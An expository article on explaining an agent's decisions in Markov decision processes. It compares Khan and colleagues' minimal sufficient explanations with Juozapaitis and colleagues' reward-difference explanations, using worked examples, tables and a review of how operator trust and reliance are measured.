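# Minimal sufficient explanations of an agent's action, and whether operators trust them

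## What an agent's choice consists of, and what it means to justify it

A minimal sufficient explanation of an agent's action is the smallest set of facts that shows why the agent prefers that action in the situation it faces. The agent is a program or machine that makes a series of choices, such as a robot, a game player or a system that recommends a person's next step. The facts come from the agent's calculation: the outcomes it expects and what each is worth, or the separate goals that its rewards reflect. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea for planning systems, with a method that finds the smallest set of expected outcomes needed to prove an action better than every alternative. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed a related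 explanation for agents that learn by trial and error. It identifies the critical reasons for preferring one action to another. Khan and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand and trust a system's plans and help designers find mistakes in the system.

### A robot with two routes

A robot carrying a parcel to a hospital ward reaches a junction. It can take a flat but crowded corridor or a steep but mostly clear ramp. Both lead to the ward's door.

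The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (junction, corridor, ramp, door), actions (which way to go, whether to unload), transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose each step in the corridor gives the robot a one-in-four chance of reaching the door and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. The chance is three in four on the ramp. A step in the corridor uses 1 unit of energy and a step on the ramp uses 6, so the rewards are −1 and −6. At the door, the robot receives 20 for the delivery minus 5 for unloading, a net reward of 15, and the task ends.

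A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Comparing policies requires deciding how much a late reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, here 0.8. Khan (2013) points out in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* that 1 − γ can equivalently be read as the chance that the process stops at each step, which may be easier to grasp. On this reading, the robot acts as if the job had a one-in-five chance of ending early at each step.

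The action value, or Q-value, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes an action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of landing in state s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The value V of being in the corridor satisfies V = −1 + 0.8 × (¾V + ¼ × 15), so V = 5. The corridor is one step from the junction, so choosing it there is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. The same calculation gives 3 for the ramp, so the robot takes the corridor. It "prefers" the corridor only in the sense that this choice has the higher value.

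### One total, two ways to split it

A person can learn very little from those two numbers. They have no natural unit. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the values would become 40 and 30, but the robot would behave exactly as before. Khan and colleagues note that rewards usually encode a preference among states rather than something tangible like money or time, and that few people can guess the probability of an event several steps ahead. The total also doesn't show what the agent stands to gain. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a car swerving in a racing game. A Q-value cannot show whether the swerve brought the car closer to the goal or kept it from hitting an obstacle.

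But the total is a sum, and a sum can be taken apart. One way is by outcome. The occupancy frequency λ(s) is the expected number of times a policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. It obeys a recursion of its own: the frequency of a state is 1 if the agent starts there (0 otherwise), plus γ times the frequency of each state that can lead to it, weighted by the transition probability. Multiply each state's frequency by its reward, add up the products, and the value comes out again:

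V = Σ λ(s) R(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action the policy gives in state s. A robot that sets off down the corridor has an occupancy frequency of 2.0 there and 0.4 at the door. The 2.0 is a reminder that these numbers are not probabilities, since an agent can spend several steps in the same place.

The other way is by reward component, a named part of the reward such as delivery or energy. Each component c has its own action value, Q_c(s, a), which counts only that kind of reward. The component values add up to the total action value: Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

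| | Corridor | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| *By outcome* | | |
| Time on the route | 2.0 × (−1) = −2 | 1.0 × (−6) = −6 |
| Arrival at the door | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |
| *By reward component* | | |
| Delivery | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Energy | −2 − 0.4 × 5 = −4 | −6 − 0.6 × 5 = −9 |
| **Action value** | **4** | **3** |

Splitting by outcome shows where the robot expects to spend its time, but it gives the door a single value of 15, which combines the delivery reward with the penalty for unloading. Splitting by component shows the competing goals but not the places, so an energy penalty of 4 could come from a long corridor or a heavy parcel. In both splits, each item is a term, and an explanation is a selection of terms.

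### Why this action, and why not that one

The terms to select depend on what the person asked. Khan and colleagues set out to answer "Why has this recommendation been made?", and a complete answer has to show that the action beats every other action the agent could have taken. Suppose the robot could also wait for a lift, with a value of 3.5. The terms in the explanation must then show that the corridor's value is above 3.5, not just above the ramp's 3.

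Juozapaitis and colleagues ask why the agent prefers one action to one other. Most of the explanation is a subtraction. Compared with the ramp, the corridor scores 5 higher on energy and 4 lower on delivery, because the parcel arrives later, so it comes out 1 ahead. Anyone can follow this comparison and argue with it (perhaps the hospital cares more about speed than the designer assumed), but it gives no information about the lift.

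Both questions concern a single action in a single state. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) distinguishes explaining a single action from explaining a particular stretch of behaviour or the whole policy. Even a single action is harder to explain than an isolated decision, such as a classifier's label for a photograph. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) observe that highlighting the input features behind an action does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Terms built from action values do relate to that objective, because they are parts of it.

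A set of terms is sufficient if it establishes the preference without support from the terms left out. A minimum set has the fewest members of any sufficient set, while a subset-minimal set is one that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. Suppose an action has one disadvantage, worth 5, and three advantages, worth 6, 3 and 3. The advantage of 6 alone outweighs the disadvantage, so the minimum set has one member. The two advantages of 3 outweigh it together but not separately, so that pair is subset-minimal, even though it is twice the size of the minimum set. When terms are plain numbers that add up, taking the largest first easily finds a minimum set. When they interact, a subset-minimal set may be the best that is practical to compute.

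The literature uses "minimal" and "minimum" inconsistently. The 2009 paper has "minimal" in its title, but its definition requires the minimum number of items, and Khan switched to "minimum" in the thesis. Juozapaitis and colleagues use both words for a set they define as having the fewest members.

### From reasoning traces to one relevant variable

People wanted such explanations before any of these methods existed. Expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, had to justify their conclusions to sceptical users. Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) reported general agreement that a knowledge-based system must be able to explain its reasoning to be useful. MYCIN, a system for medical diagnosis, did this by exposing its trace. When a user asked why it needed some piece of information, it displayed the rule that required the information and the conclusion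 the rule could lead to. According to Khan, critics objected that traces contained too much and that a rule can be correct without containing its own justification. Xplain, a later system, therefore kept a separate store of knowledge about the domain, and MYCIN's successor NEOMYCIN recorded the strategy behind the order of the rules.

An MDP has no comparable trace. A program typically solves one by value iteration, which starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the equation for action values to all the states until the values stop changing much. A log of that process would be useless to a reader because there can be so many states. One of Khan's models, which advises students on their courses, has 117.4 million. Few people doubt the procedure anyway. Khan argues that an expert needs to see which of the inputs, the probabilities and rewards, led to the result.

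An early attempt to supply this was an assistant that Elizalde and colleagues built for training power plant operators. On a simulator, trainees used control valves to bring an unstable water level in a steam drum back to a safe state. An MDP supplied the recommended actions, and a human expert wrote the explanations, each based on one relevant variable. For example, the operator should close the feed-water valve because the plant is not generating any power. *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) reports a controlled experiment with ten potential users, comparing a group that received explanations with a group that received only advice. When both groups later faced similar situations without the assistant, the group that had seen explanations did significantly better. The experiment was small and did not test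 automatically generated explanations.

Writing explanations by hand was slow, so the team looked for a way to compute the relevant variable, an approach they had first presented in 2007. Their program takes the current state, varies one variable while holding the others fixed, and records the difference between the highest and lowest resulting state values. It selects the variable with the largest difference. If variables tie, it counts how often changing each one would alter the optimal action. This procedure picked the same variable as the expert in all ten cases they tried. In a companion talk, *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008), they tested the two rules on 30 states and again found strong agreement in general, with the rule based on value giving more specific answers.

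Agreement with an expert is some evidence that the variable is sensible to mention, but it doesn't make the explanation sufficient. In the hospital, the variable with the widest gap might well be whether the robot has a parcel, since it can earn no reward without one. Having a parcel greatly affects the value of the state but doesn't explain why the corridor is better than the ramp. Khan similarly objects that a meaningful explanation may need several variables together, and that the method uses changes in value when it could follow an action's long-term effects. He classes these explanations as reconstructive, meaning that they give the user an intuition without mirroring how the system reached its decision, and doubts that they would help anyone debug a model.

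### Operators, and four things to measure in them

Elizalde's operators were operators in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere the word has to include anyone who supervises an agent, acts on its advice or can overrule it. Khan and colleagues wrote for undergraduates choosing courses, and for caregivers who check the prompts a system gives to people with dementia as they wash their hands. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* (2011) distinguishes people who use the recommendations from designers who debug the model, and Juozapaitis and colleagues' first intended audience was experts in reinforcement learning. Experiment participants often belong to none of these groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice, and 20 of those studies used lay people or crowd workers.

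Such studies vary a good deal in what they measure as trust. Most of the field takes its definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust matters most where people cannot fully understand the automation, as is usual for someone facing an MDP. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they ask about it, for instance with a twelve-item questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000.

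Reliance is the behaviour of following the agent's advice. If the advice is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 30 minutes, hears 20 from the system and settles on 25 has a weight of 0.5. For a choice between actions, researchers can use the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people change after they see the advice.

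Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether people rely on an aid. Scharowski and colleagues suspect that findings on whether transparency increases trust conflict partly because some teams measure the percentage of predictions that people followed, others use a questionnaire score, and both call the result trust.

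More trust is not necessarily better. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do, so that people neither misuse it nor leave it unused. A stricter version applies case by case: trust should be high when the agent is right and low when it is wrong. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), a study of image classifiers, measures this with two percentages. Of the cases the model gets right, how many did the person expect it to get right? And of those it gets wrong, how many did the person expect it to get wrong? A person who scores 90% and 25% has confidence in a good system and little ability to spot its failures. (The same study gives the name "reliance" to a combination of these percentages, although they record predictions and nobody has to follow any advice.)

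A mental model is a person's understanding of how the agent decides. Researchers can ask people to describe it or to rate how well they understand, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record users' opinions and don't show whether an explanation works in practice. They want tests based on what people can do. One such test is to have people predict the agent's action. For example, the hospital robot might be given a lighter parcel, so that a step on the ramp uses 4 units of energy and everything else stays the same. The ramp is then worth 5 and the corridor still 4, so the robot takes the ramp. Operators have grounds to predict this if they understand the trade-off between energy and delay, but not if they have only noticed that the robot usually takes the corridor.

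## The smallest set of outcomes that proves an action best

A true statement in an action's favour does not show that the action is best, because inferior actions have advantages too. The hospital robot would deliver its parcel sooner by the ramp, yet the corridor is the better choice. The Waterloo team's first automatic explanations did not rule out the possibility that another action was better. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2008) describes a program that fills in ready-made sentences about where an action leads. One such sentence describes the action as the only one with more than a 50% chance of reaching a "preferred scenario", a set of states with a high reward. The test case was an MDP that recommends pairs of elective courses to computer science students, with one reward for passing six courses and another for covering three subject areas.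 A pair that gave a student the best chance of covering the areas but a poor chance of passing six courses would qualify for a favourable sentence even if another pair had a higher value.

The following year, Khan and colleagues introduced the minimal sufficient explanation (MSE), which also requires the statements together to guarantee that the action has a higher value than any alternative. An MSE is a set that meets this requirement with the fewest statements.

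### A floor under the action's value

Each statement corresponds to a term, so the number of terms has to be manageable, and one term per state would mean 117.4 million terms in the course-advising model. Khan and colleagues instead group states by reward. Their models are factored MDPs, in which each state is a combination of variables such as grades, courses passed and terms remaining. A scenario is the set of all states that share particular values of some of these variables. Each reward component can take only a few values, and each value has its own scenario. The component for passing courses has two scenarios, one in which the student has passed six courses and one in which the student has not. A term is the occupancy frequency of one scenario multiplied by its reward. This combines the two ways of splitting the robot's value, by separating the goals and then the outcomes within each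 goal.

An explanation E is a set of such terms, and its value is

V_E = Σ λ_i r_i (for terms i in E) + Σ λ_j m_j (for terms j not in E)

Here λ is the frequency of a scenario when the agent takes the chosen action and then follows the optimal policy, r is the scenario's reward, and m is the lowest reward that the same component can give. Included terms count at their true value. Omitted terms count as if every visit earned the worst possible reward. The real rewards cannot be lower than that, so V_E is a floor under the action's value. The explanation is sufficient if the floor is higher than the value of every alternative:

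V_E > Q(s, a) for every action a except the chosen one

Each Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the optimal policy, so every alternative is compared using its best possible continuation. In practice, the program only has to check the alternative with the highest value.

Counting omitted terms at their worst, rather than leaving them out of the sum, prevents an explanation from hiding penalties. Suppose an action earns 80 from reaching a goal and loses 20 for the energy it uses, for a value of 60. If the energy term were left out, the action would appear to beat a rival worth 70, which is the better action. When the lowest reward is above zero, counting omitted terms at their worst also makes explanations shorter, because the sum then includes rewards the action is certain to receive.

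The full calculation for that action covers 10 steps without discounting. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and the agent reaches it 0.8 times on average. Using energy gives a penalty of 5, and the agent uses it in 4 of the 10 steps.

| Term | Frequency | Reward | True value | Value if omitted | Gain from including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| No energy used | 6 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 30 |
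| Goal not reached | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy used | 4 | −5 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **60** | **−50** | **110** |

With every term omitted, the floor is −50, the value the action would have if the agent never reached the goal and used energy at every step. Including the goal term raises the floor by 80, to 30. If the runner-up is worth 20, that term alone proves the action best. If the runner-up is worth 45, the explanation also needs the term for steps without energy use, which raises the floor by another 30, to the action's true value of 60.

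The term for steps without energy use adds nothing to the action's value, since its reward is zero, but it matters to the proof because it rules out a penalty of 5 in each of those six steps. The term for steps with energy use contributes −20 to the value but has no gain, because the floor already assumes the lowest reward for those steps. Any scenario with the lowest reward its component can give likewise has no gain, so it never appears in an MSE. Khan and colleagues suggest that the MSE implicitly shows when an action avoids a dead end, since a dead end would be a scenario with a low reward that the action seldom reaches. If the dead end has the lowest reward, though, the MSE can show this only through a high frequency of states that are not dead ends.

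### From the model to a sentence

The designer supplies the states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and a standard method such as value iteration finds the optimal policy. When someone asks about an action, the program works through five steps.

1. It finds the scenario for each value of each reward component. The reward function already contains this information.
2. It computes how often each action leads to each scenario, using the recursion for occupancy frequencies.
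3. For each term, it computes the true value λr and the worst-case value λm.
4. It sorts the terms by gain, λ(r − m), from largest to smallest, and adds them one at a time until the floor is higher than the runner-up's value.
5. It turns each selected term into a sentence.

The second step takes most of the computation. Solving the frequency equations directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, which is impractical for millions of states. The program instead uses algebraic decision diagrams, a data structure that merges states with identical values, and sums over irrelevant variables without listing every state. According to Khan, the running time in practice often grows more slowly than the number of states.

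Sorting by gain rather than true value is essential. Khan and colleagues describe both orders in the 2009 paper, the second in passing, and *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* first defined "gain" explicitly in 2011. In the table, two terms have a true value of zero, but one adds 30 to the floor and the other adds nothing. A program that sorted by true value might pick the useless term first and produce three sentences when two would be enough. Anyone implementing the method from Khan's thesis should follow the prose, not the pseudocode. The pseudocode's stopping test is reversed, and one line subtracts a term's gain where it should subtract the worst-case value.

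### Why the procedure always finds a smallest set

When one action is strictly better than all the others, the full set of terms is sufficient to prove it best. With every term included, no term is counted at its worst value, so the floor equals the action's true value, which is higher than every alternative's. Since there are finitely many sets, a smallest sufficient set must exist.

This argument fails when actions tie. If two actions have the same value, the floor under one cannot exceed the value of the other. Khan and colleagues state that an MSE exists for any state, which is true only if sufficiency means that the floor is at least as high as the value of every alternative. Their text uses both this condition and the stricter one, which requires the floor to be higher than every alternative. Meeting the weaker condition proves that no alternative is better, which is all that anyone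 can prove about a tie. Neither condition can justify an inferior action, because its floor is no higher than its own value, which is below that of the best action.

Taking the largest gains first gives the fewest terms because the gains add up, and including one term doesn't change another's gain. For example, the three terms with the largest gains produce the highest floor that any three can, so if they aren't sufficient, no other set of three is. The program stops at the first number of terms that works, so no smaller set can be sufficient. Another set of the same size may also be sufficient, for instance when two terms have equal gains.

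A larger lead over the runner-up can allow a shorter explanation. The floor starts at the action's true value, and each omitted term lowers it by that term's gain. An explanation can therefore leave out terms as long as their gains add up to less than the lead. In the example, a runner-up worth 20 leaves a lead of 40, enough to drop the energy term and its gain of 30. A runner-up worth 45 leaves a lead of only 15, so the energy term must stay.

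### Changing the units of the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what an agent does, and in many problems neither does adding a constant to each. Khan and colleagues wanted the MSE to stay the same under these changes too, so that a designer who sees an explanation change knows that the model itself has changed.

To prove that it does, let H be the total occupancy frequency of all the scenarios of one component. Every step falls into exactly one of these scenarios, so H is the number of steps (10 in the example) or, with discounting, the discounted number of steps. H is the same for every component and every action. We then replace each reward r by kr + c, where k is positive, in a model with n components.

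The lowest reward of a component changes from m to km + c, so a term's gain becomes

λ[(kr + c) − (km + c)] = kλ(r − m)

which is k times the old gain. The floor with everything omitted changes from B to kB + cnH, because each of the n components receives the constant c for a total frequency of H. Adding the gains of the included terms gives

new V_E = kV_E + cnH

The value of an alternative is also a sum of frequencies times rewards, with the same total frequency, so

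new Q = kQ + cnH

Since k is positive, the new V_E is above the new Q exactly when the old V_E was above the old Q. The same sets of terms are therefore sufficient before and after the change, so the same sets are the smallest.

If we double every reward in the example and add 3, the floor from the goal term rises from 30 to 120, and the rivals' values rise from 20 and 45 to 100 and 150. One term is still enough to beat the first rival but not the second. The added constant can differ between components, but the multiplier must be the same for all of them, because changing it for only some would alter how much one goal matters relative to another.

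The proof in the 2009 paper, which Khan's thesis repeats, reaches the right conclusion, but its reasoning has errors. Two of its sums contain a stray factor r, and it assumes that the explanation's value is higher than that of any policy, which cannot be true of the optimal policy. *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010) gives the sums without the stray factor.

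The invariance claim depends on H being the same for every action, and in tasks that can end early it isn't. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are optimal when episodes vary in length, though not when tasks have a fixed length or go on for ever. The hospital robot's episodes vary in length. Its total discounted frequency, counting the junction, is 3.4 by the corridor and 2.6 by the ramp. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the corridor's value from 4 to −2.8 and the ramp's from 3 to −2.2, so the robot now takes the ramp. In the thesis, Khan extends the algorithm to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal but keeps the invariance claim without an exception for them. In such tasks a designer can safely multiply the rewards by a positive number but not add a constant to them.

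### How many terms two models needed

Khan and colleagues computed MSEs in two models. The course-advising MDP covers a student's last three terms, with 21 possible pairs of electives in each. It predicts results from the grade records of about 14,000 undergraduates, and it gives its two rewards only at the end of the last term so that a student who meets a requirement early isn't rewarded repeatedly. The handwashing MDP comes from an earlier model by Hoey and colleagues, in which the system could not directly observe the state of the person it prompts. Khan and colleagues simplified that model by assuming that it could. The resulting MDP has 207,360 states, 25 actions, a horizon of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95.

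The table shows how many starting states needed an MSE of each size. The ratio is the second-best action's value divided by the best action's value, averaged over those states, so a ratio near 1 means the two actions have nearly equal values.

| Terms in the MSE | Course advising: states | Ratio | Handwashing: states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
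| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0 | – | 25 | 0.69 |
| **All** | **182** | | **382** | |

The course-advising model has four terms, but no MSE in it could have more than two, because each of its two components has two values and the lower value of each has zero gain. In the 48 states where the MSE had two terms, it therefore left out only terms with zero gain. The handwashing result is stronger evidence that the method shortens explanations. That model has 19 terms, from components with 2, 2 and 15 values. At least three of the terms have zero gain, which leaves up to 16 candidates, and the MSE used between two and six, or about three on average.

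Explanations were generally longer when the runner-up was closer, as expected from the arithmetic. The relationship is loose, particularly in handwashing, where the average ratio hardly differs between explanations with four terms and those with six. Length depends on how the gains are distributed as well as on the lead over the runner-up, because one large gain can replace several small ones.

Generating an explanation took about 1 second for course advising and 4 seconds for handwashing on a laptop with a 1.66 GHz Pentium IV processor. These times exclude solving the MDP and identifying the second-best action, which the team had done beforehand. Course advising was faster even though its model had over 500 times as many states. Khan and colleagues attribute this to its simpler reward function, and looking 3 steps ahead instead of 100 presumably also helped.

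### What the sentences leave out

The program chooses among three templates by comparing how often the action reaches a scenario with how often the other actions do. If the action's frequency is the highest by a significant margin, which the team set at twice the next highest, the sentence presents it as the only action likely to lead there. If its frequency is the highest by a smaller margin, the sentence gives the frequency and adds that it is "as high as any other action". Otherwise, the sentence gives only the frequency. The first two templates also have versions for the lowest frequency.

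One of the published explanations gives a single reason for recommending the courses CS343 and CS448: they are likely to take the student to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as any other action. The template uses this wording for anything from an exact tie to a frequency just short of twice the next highest, so the next-best pair might reach six courses 0.85 times or 0.44 times. A student could reasonably read the sentence as describing a tie and wonder why the system didn't recommend the other pair.

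More seriously, the sentence doesn't contain the proof. Poupart and colleagues work through an example in which meeting each of the two degree requirements earns a reward of 100. The best action meets the course requirement 0.67 times and the area requirement 0.95 times, so it is worth 162. The runner-up meets them 0.25 and 0.68 times and is worth 93. The area term alone guarantees the best action at least 95, which is more than 93, so the MSE has one term. Under the template rules, the student would read only that the recommended courses lead to full coverage of the areas about 0.95 times, which is as high as for any other action. To check the proof, the student would also need to know that covering the areas has a reward of 100, that the omitted terms can't contribute less than zero, and that the runner-up is worth 93, none of which the sentence states.

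The frequencies can also mislead. In the handwashing model, one explanation for doing nothing is that it leads to states without a prompt about 12.71 times. At a discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies over 100 steps add up to only about 20, so 12.71 is well over half. But a caregiver who knows that the model looks 100 steps ahead might conclude that the system will prompt most of the time. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need discounting explained if a frequency looks odd.

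The team left out the rewards because they considered numerical utilities "harder to grasp" than frequencies. They also turned the frequencies into percentages for the students who evaluated the system. This is legitimate in course advising because the final term happens only once. One of those explanations gives a 79% chance of completing six electives, "as high as any other combination", and a 74% chance of covering all the areas, with no comparison. Someone who knows the templates can infer from the missing comparison that another pair of courses has a better chance of covering the areas.

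In 2011, Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith raised a different objection in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*. They describe the MSE as a "most coverage" heuristic, which accounts for some minimum level of the value a policy will earn. They think it is mathematically sound and will convince people who understand probabilistic planning, but is less convincing to the average person, who reasons poorly with probabilities. Their own system selects whatever true statements are likely to persuade. They offered this claim about users as an intuition and had not yet run their planned user study. Khan's thesis considers similar ways of winning acceptance, such as adding irrelevant information or presenting bad outcomes as small gains, but sets them aside because its explanations are for experts who want to find out whether the model is right.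 Yet the sentences serve those experts poorly too. The program has already computed the rewards, the floor and the runner-up's value, and printing them beside the sentences would let an expert check the whole argument.

Even then, the proof would hold only within the model. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* acknowledges that the method cannot justify the probabilities or rewards. If the grade records make a hard course look easy, the MSE will prove that the wrong course is best. It also doesn't trace a frequency back to its causes, so a student who reads "0.86 times" cannot tell whether the number depends on past grades, prerequisites or something else. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this criticism in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*. They class the MSE among heuristic methods that need little computation but usually analyse a single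 part of the MDP, in this case the reward function, and have few, if any, theoretical advantages. They are right about the MSE's scope, but the claim about theoretical advantages is too harsh, since the MSE is guaranteed to be sufficient and of minimum size.

The MSE also isn't designed to show where the chosen action differs most from a rival. In the example from Poupart and colleagues, the best action leads the runner-up by 42 on the course requirement and by 27 on the area requirement. The MSE includes only the area term, because that term has the larger gain. When students asked why one action was better than another, Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for the action the student preferred. In this case the student would see 0.95 for the recommended courses and 0.68 for the alternative. This is easier to interpret than "as high as any other action", but the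 student still can't tell whether the alternative makes up the difference on the requirement that the explanation leaves out.

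## The critical reasons for preferring one action to another

To find out whether an alternative makes up in one respect for what it loses in another, a person needs the difference between the two actions on every component of the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation (RDX). For component c, the difference between actions a₁ and a₂ in state s is

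Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Because the component values add up to the action value, the differences add up to the gap between the two actions' values. In the course-advising example with two rewards of 100, the differences are 67 − 25 = +42 for the course requirement and 95 − 68 = +27 for the area requirement, so an RDX would show the student that the alternative is worse on both.

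Most choices involve a trade-off. Suppose a delivery drone can fly straight across a building site or take a detour around it.

| Component | Straight across | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Time | −10 | −25 | +15 |
| Battery | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Crash risk | −45 | −4 | −41 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **10** | **+18** |

An RDX leaves nothing out, so it is always sufficient, but it can be long. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward is the sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Their minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) reduces the RDX to two short lists: critical advantages and critical disadvantages.

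### The fewest advantages that win

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Let d be the total size of the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c| (for components with Δ_c < 0)

MSX⁺ = arg min |M| such that Σ Δ_c > d (summing over the components c in M)

Here M is any set of components and |M| is the number of its members. To find MSX⁺, a program sorts the advantages from largest to smallest and adds them up until the sum exceeds d. The drone's disadvantages total 42. Delivery contributes only 40, and adding time brings the sum to 55, so MSX⁺ is {delivery, time}.

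The negative part, MSX⁻, answers a follow-up question: which disadvantages make all of those advantages necessary? Its threshold is the "just-insufficient advantage" v, which is the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one:

v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c (both over the components c in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ = arg min |M| such that Σ −Δ_c > v (summing over the components c in M)

For the drone, v is 55 − 15 = 40. This is the most that can remain after dropping a member of MSX⁺, since dropping delivery would leave only 15. Any disadvantages that add up to more than 40 therefore show that neither advantage is enough without the other. Crash risk alone is 41, so the negative part is {crash risk}. In words, the drone flies straight across because a better chance of delivery and a shorter flight together outweigh all the disadvantages of that route, and both are needed to outweigh the crash risk.

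The negative part was added later. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues defined the MSX as a set of advantages only. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) also kept only the positive part when they adapted the idea to values that are not simple sums. An operator who reads only "delivery and time" would not learn that the drone's choice also raises the risk of a crash.

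Several sets may tie for the smallest. Delivery and battery would also outweigh the drone's disadvantages, with a sum of 45. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the set with the larger sum, which the sorting procedure finds anyway. If the advantages are equal, another rule is needed. For example, if there are eight advantages of 10 each and the disadvantages total 35, any four advantages are enough, and there are 70 ways to choose them. The program then picks the first set in lexicographic order, which is in effect alphabetical. The negative part follows the same rules, with larger disadvantages first.

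### How critical the critical reasons are

If both routes took equally long, the drone would still fly straight across. The straight route would lose its time advantage of 15, but its overall lead would only fall from 18 to 3, and battery would replace time in the explanation. Without the delivery advantage, however, the drone would take the detour. The MSX presents both advantages as critical. A reader who also knows the lead can tell them apart, because losing an advantage changes the choice only if the advantage is larger than the lead. If the two are equal, the routes tie.

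The disadvantages that the MSX omits always add up to less than the smallest advantage it includes. If m is that advantage, the advantages in MSX⁺ add up to v + m, which is more than d. The disadvantages in MSX⁻ add up to more than v, so the omitted ones must add up to less than m. For the drone, the omitted noise penalty is 1 and the smallest included advantage is 15. The omitted advantages have no such limit. An action could have a hundred more advantages, and the MSX would omit them all if those already included outweighed the disadvantages.

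This limit on omitted disadvantages applies to expected values, which can make a rare disaster look trivial. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident with a penalty of 1,000 has the same expected penalty as a certain noise penalty of 1. The MSX would omit either, though an operator would probably want to know about the risk of an accident.

Juozapaitis and colleagues intend the MSX to prove that the agent prefers one action to the other. A reader who sees only its two lists cannot fully check that proof. The drone's lists contain advantages of 55 and a disadvantage of 41, but the proof needs the total disadvantage, d, which is 42. Printing d next to the lists would solve this.

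The lists also depend on how the designer divides up the reward. If a designer combined delivery and crash risk into a single component called "safe delivery", the drone would behave exactly as before, but the new component's difference would be −1. The disadvantages would then total 2, the positive part would be {time}, and the explanation would not show that the drone trades a higher crash risk for a better chance of delivery.

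### Predicted disadvantages instead of worst-case ones

The earlier robot example shows how the MSX differs from the MSE. The robot's action has a value of 80 for reaching the goal and −20 for energy, for a total of 60. The alternative action has values of 60 and −15, for a total of 45.

Against this rival, the MSE needs both the goal term and the term for steps without energy use, because leaving out the second would mean counting energy at its worst-case penalty of 50. In the RDX, the robot's action is 20 ahead on the goal and 5 behind on energy. The positive part of the MSX is {goal}, v is 20 − 20 = 0, and the negative part is {energy}. The MSX needs only one advantage because it compares the action's predicted energy penalty of 20 with the rival's 15, instead of assuming the worst case of 50.

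Juozapaitis and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an agent's preferences rest on what it predicted, not on the worst that could happen. They also say that Khan and colleagues' definition is stricter and will produce larger explanations. The claim about size is correct for the advantages, at least when both actions lead to the same number of steps. The terms in an MSE are enough to favor the action even when every omitted component counts at its worst. On those components, the action cannot actually fall further behind the rival than it would at its worst. The advantages among the included components must therefore outweigh all the predicted disadvantages, so MSX⁺ never needs more members than the MSE has terms.

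If we count both lists, however, the MSE and the MSX each have two items for this rival. Against a weaker rival with values of 30 and −10, the MSE contains only the goal term, while the MSX still contains one advantage and one disadvantage. Including the disadvantage is useful because it shows the operator what the robot gives up, but it makes the explanation longer.

The two methods also need different information. An MSE requires occupancy frequencies and the lowest reward each component can give, which a planning system has in its model. An MSX requires only the component values of two actions. An agent that learns by trial and error can supply these without a model if it learns them accurately.

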